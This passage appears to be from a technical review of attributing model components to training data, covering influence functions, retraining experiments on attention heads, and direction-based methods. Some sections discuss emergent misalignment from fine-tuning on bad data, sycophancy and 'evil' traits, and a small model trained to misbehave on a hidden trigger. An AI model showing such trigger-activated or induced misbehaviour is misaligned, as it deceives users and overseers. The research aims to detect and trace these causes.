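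Randomness in training is a bigger problem for hidden units than for outputs. Two image classifiers trained on the same data both have an output for "sports car", but neuron 1506 in one may have no counterpart in the other. Retraining experiments on a single unit therefore have to use the same starting weights and data order each time.

A related method measures whether a component's behaviour and the loss on a piece of text vary together as the weights fluctuate, which avoids inverting the Hessian. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls this covariance a susceptibility and interprets it as the component's response to extra weight on that text. So far the method has worked mainly in very small language models. *Structural Inference* (2025), which applied it to attention heads, cautions that the tokens with the most extreme values don't necessarily indicate what a head does.

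### Attention heads and their training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports the most thorough retraining experiments on internal components. The experiments covered two kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" it makes B more likely.

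An attention head produces a vector, so they needed a score to serve as the target:

- For previous-token heads, the score was the average attention to the preceding token in random sequences.
- For induction heads, it was the amount the head directly added to the logit of the token to be copied, in random sequences that repeat.

The influence calculation used only the head's own weights. This takes much less computation than using the whole network, but it misses training examples that affect the head through earlier layers. For instance, an induction head can depend on an earlier previous-token head, and the calculation would miss text that strengthened only the earlier head.

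The main experiments used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each model, Chen and colleagues found the period of training in which the head forms and scored every training sequence in it, about a million in the smallest model. They then repeated that part of training in several ways:

- **Removal:** they blocked the weight updates from the highest-scoring sequences.
- **Repetition:** they inserted extra copies of the highest-scoring sequences.
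- **Controls:** they did the same with random sequences.

The researchers kept the random seeds and data order the same throughout. Nearly all the changes involved at most 10% of the sequences in the period, but for the induction head in the largest model they repeated about 12%.

Removing the high-scoring sequences delayed or weakened the head's formation, repeating them sped it up, and the random controls had almost no effect. The researchers tracked induction heads by where they attended but ranked sequences by the head's effect on logits, so they didn't measure success with the same score they used to select the data. In the smallest model, they got consistent results with a third measure, which was how much the correct token's logit fell when they switched the head off.

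But the scores eventually converged to similar levels whether the researchers had removed the selected sequences or repeated them. The selected data affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. In another test, the researchers blocked the updates from a random 95% of the sequences in the period, and the induction score still rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads are a product of the training data as a whole. There may be no small set of examples whose removal would prevent such a head from forming.

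The highest-scoring sequences for induction heads were full of repetition, which makes sense for heads that copy repeated patterns. They included XML, LaTeX, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether a simple search for repetition would work as well, the researchers built a control set from similar sources with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences. This set sped up the head's formation less than the sequences chosen by influence did, so the influence scores reflected more than the number of repeated phrases.

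Data that influences one head also influences similar heads. Sequences chosen for one induction head had roughly ten times as much estimated influence on other induction heads as on heads of other kinds. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head stopped copying patterns. A training example may therefore promote a behaviour without determining which unit performs it. This limits how specifically we can explain what produced one unit.

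The evidence for other units and larger models is preliminary. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply the method to neurons, using the activation on suitable inputs as the target, but report no results. They also show the top-ranked text for two sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The top-ranked text was mathematical formulas for a feature associated with LaTeX and heavily formatted text for one associated with line breaks. They did not retrain the model without those examples, and simply searching for text that activates the features would probably produce similar lists. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they also inspected only the top-ranked text, and scoring took 384 GPU-hours for the larger model.

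### Directions and fine-tuning data

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a direction in the network's activations, taken from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, back to training examples. They argue that researchers who trace one particular response tend to find training examples with similar wording, while a direction can represent the trait a researcher cares about.

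They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half normal answers and half bad ones. They targeted directions for "evil" and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. For the input $x$, they used the fine-tuned model's answers to test questions, choosing the five that showed the trait most strongly.

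They ranked the training examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then rated how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They compared four ways of ranking:

- Concept Influence, which estimates influence on the direction
- ordinary influence functions, which estimate influence on the response
- projection difference, which measures how much more active the direction is on the training answer than on the model's own answer to the same prompt
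- simple projection, which uses only the direction's activation on the training example

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Dataset | Evil | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned opinions | Concept Influence best; projections beat ordinary influence | Projection difference best |
| Bad medical advice | Concept Influence best; projections beat ordinary influence | Projection difference best |
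| Insecure code | Concept Influence best | Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence |
| Mistakes in school mathematics | Concept Influence best; simple projection sometimes fails completely | Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence |

For Llama, ordinary influence functions again did worse than the methods based on directions, and simple projection worked well in several cases. Fine-tuning Llama on insecure code caused no misalignment, so the methods couldn't be compared on that dataset.

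The selected examples sometimes had large effects. Fine-tuning Qwen on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning on just the top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times higher. Part of this increase is expected because half of the full dataset is normal answers, so any method that separates the two halves should produce a more concentrated set of bad examples.

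These results support using a direction as the target more strongly than they support using gradients. On Open Assistant, a real dataset of conversations, simple projection did best, although it needs the least computation. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its score on a benchmark of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that simple projection ranked safest gave the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8. However, these differences in the evil score are small on a 100-point scale.

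Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by the sparse autoencoder features active on them. For an answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions picked out groups such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence picked out criminality and conspiracy theories. They report that the top group for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the one for ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little because Concept Influence measures change in an activation and ordinary influence functions measure change in a loss.

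Researchers traced learned features back to training examples in a 33-million-parameter model that they had trained to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger. With the best set of features, the method ranked the examples that taught this behaviour above normal ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where guessing would give 0.5. But all of those examples contained the same trigger, which probably made them easy to distinguish.

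In the fine-tuning experiments, as in the tests on image generators, the researchers measured the model's behaviour but not the target itself. To show that the data changed the behaviour by strengthening the direction, they would have to measure the direction's activation on the same inputs after each retraining.

### From influence to projection difference

The methods differ greatly in cost. Kowal and colleagues timed each on 1,000 training examples:

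| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Simple projection | 57 |

The first two running times don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference takes longer than simple projection because the model has to generate its own answer to every prompt.

Projection difference comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others, which used it to find fine-tuning data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Kowal and colleagues connect it to the full influence formula by a series of simplifications. Let $a$ be the activations of the layer where $v$ lies, and start from

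$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

1. Replace $H$ with the identity matrix. This ignores the curvature of the loss and leaves $-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top\nabla_\theta L(z)$.
2. Apply the chain rule. Let $J_x$ and $J_z$ hold the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the weights, for the inputs $x$ and $z$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the activations. The score becomes $-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top g$. This step adds no further approximation, because weights after the layer can't affect the target.
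3. Replace $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix. This assumes that a change in the activations on the training example carries over unchanged to the test input. The score is now $-v^\top g$, which no longer depends on $x$ at all.
4. Replace $-g$ with a difference in activations. Moving the activations along $-g$ lowers the loss on the training answer $r$. The substitution assumes that this direction matches the difference between the activations on $r$ and those on the model's own answer $r'$ to the same prompt $q$:

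$$v^\top\big[a(q,r)-a(q,r')\big].$$

The projection difference is the projection of the model's activations on the training answer onto a direction $v$, minus the same projection for the model's own answer. The simple projection, $v^\top a(q,r)$, uses only the training answer $r$ to the prompt $q$. If the projection is 3 for both answers, the projection difference is 0, because the model already behaves that way, but the simple projection is still 3.

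Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign in most of these steps, but the argument requires it because step 4 would otherwise replace the gradient with a difference that points the opposite way.

The paper describes the projection methods as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which seems too generous. Steps 1 and 3 replace matrices that could be far from the identity, and step 4 replaces the gradient with a different quantity that may not point the same way. The derivation gives a reason to try projection difference but doesn't bound the error.

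The assumption in step 3 may also explain where the projections failed. It is most plausible when the training and test inputs are alike, as with misaligned opinions and questions that invite evil answers. It is much less plausible when the training data consists of wrong answers to school mathematics, and the projections became unreliable in that case. The full formula keeps the connection between the training and test inputs.

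### What retraining can establish

An influence score is a prediction that researchers can test by retraining the model. If removing the selected examples changes a unit more than removing the same number of random examples, the selected examples had a causal effect under those training conditions. The experiments on attention heads meet this standard.

The effect of removing a set of training examples doesn't show the effect of removing each one. Removing one of ten identical documents may change nothing even if removing all ten would, just as deleting one of two redundant words from a review can leave a unit's activation unchanged. In a large dataset, the effect of one example may also be smaller than the difference between two training runs on the same data.

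A successful removal also does not identify which property of the examples mattered. The XML files that helped form induction heads contain repetition, but also tags, encoded data and unusual tokens. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that the relevant property is structure. They had a language model extract patterns from the top sequences and write programs to generate synthetic text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% by the end of the training period, compared with adding nothing.

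*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), by Luo, Wang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against relying on influence scores. The team, which includes all three developers of Mechanistic Data Attribution, ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they then deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking or doubled their weight. The influence formula is supposed to predict the effects of these changes, but the effects were inconsistent, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and did not reliably exceed those of changing random examples. Using larger or smaller weights didn't help.

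They found a similar result for refusing harmful requests. On one benchmark, OLMo2-7B scored 0.792 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting either the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal or those that supposedly weakened it gave a score of 0.784.

Although the rankings failed to predict the effect of removing examples, they did identify examples where changing the answer mattered. Luo and colleagues kept the prompts of the selected examples but rewrote the answers to decline. The models then declined unanswerable questions more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples.

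It isn't clear why removal worked for attention heads and not here. Chen and colleagues used much smaller models and removed a larger share of the training data, during the short period when the head was forming. They also studied one component, while Luo and colleagues targeted the model's output. Any of these differences could explain the results.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores another way, by controlling which examples could teach a model a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any sentence that contained it. If only the first model learned it, the removed sentences must have been responsible, and influence functions should rank them highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. How often they did depended on what the model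 was learning, its size and how the Hessian was approximated. The researchers also traced outputs, so the rates may differ for hidden units.

One part of their method would transfer easily. They compare an example's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. For a hidden unit, the corresponding target is the difference between its activations on two inputs, such as a sentence about a boat and the same sentence about a car:

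$$\mathcal I_v(z;x)-\mathcal I_v(z;x')=-\big[\nabla_\theta f_v(x)-\nabla_\theta f_v(x')\big]^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A training example that raises the unit's activation about equally on all inputs gets a high score for the boat sentence alone, but a score near zero for the difference between the boat and car sentences. Scoring the difference therefore comes closer to identifying the examples that led the unit to respond differently to boats and cars.
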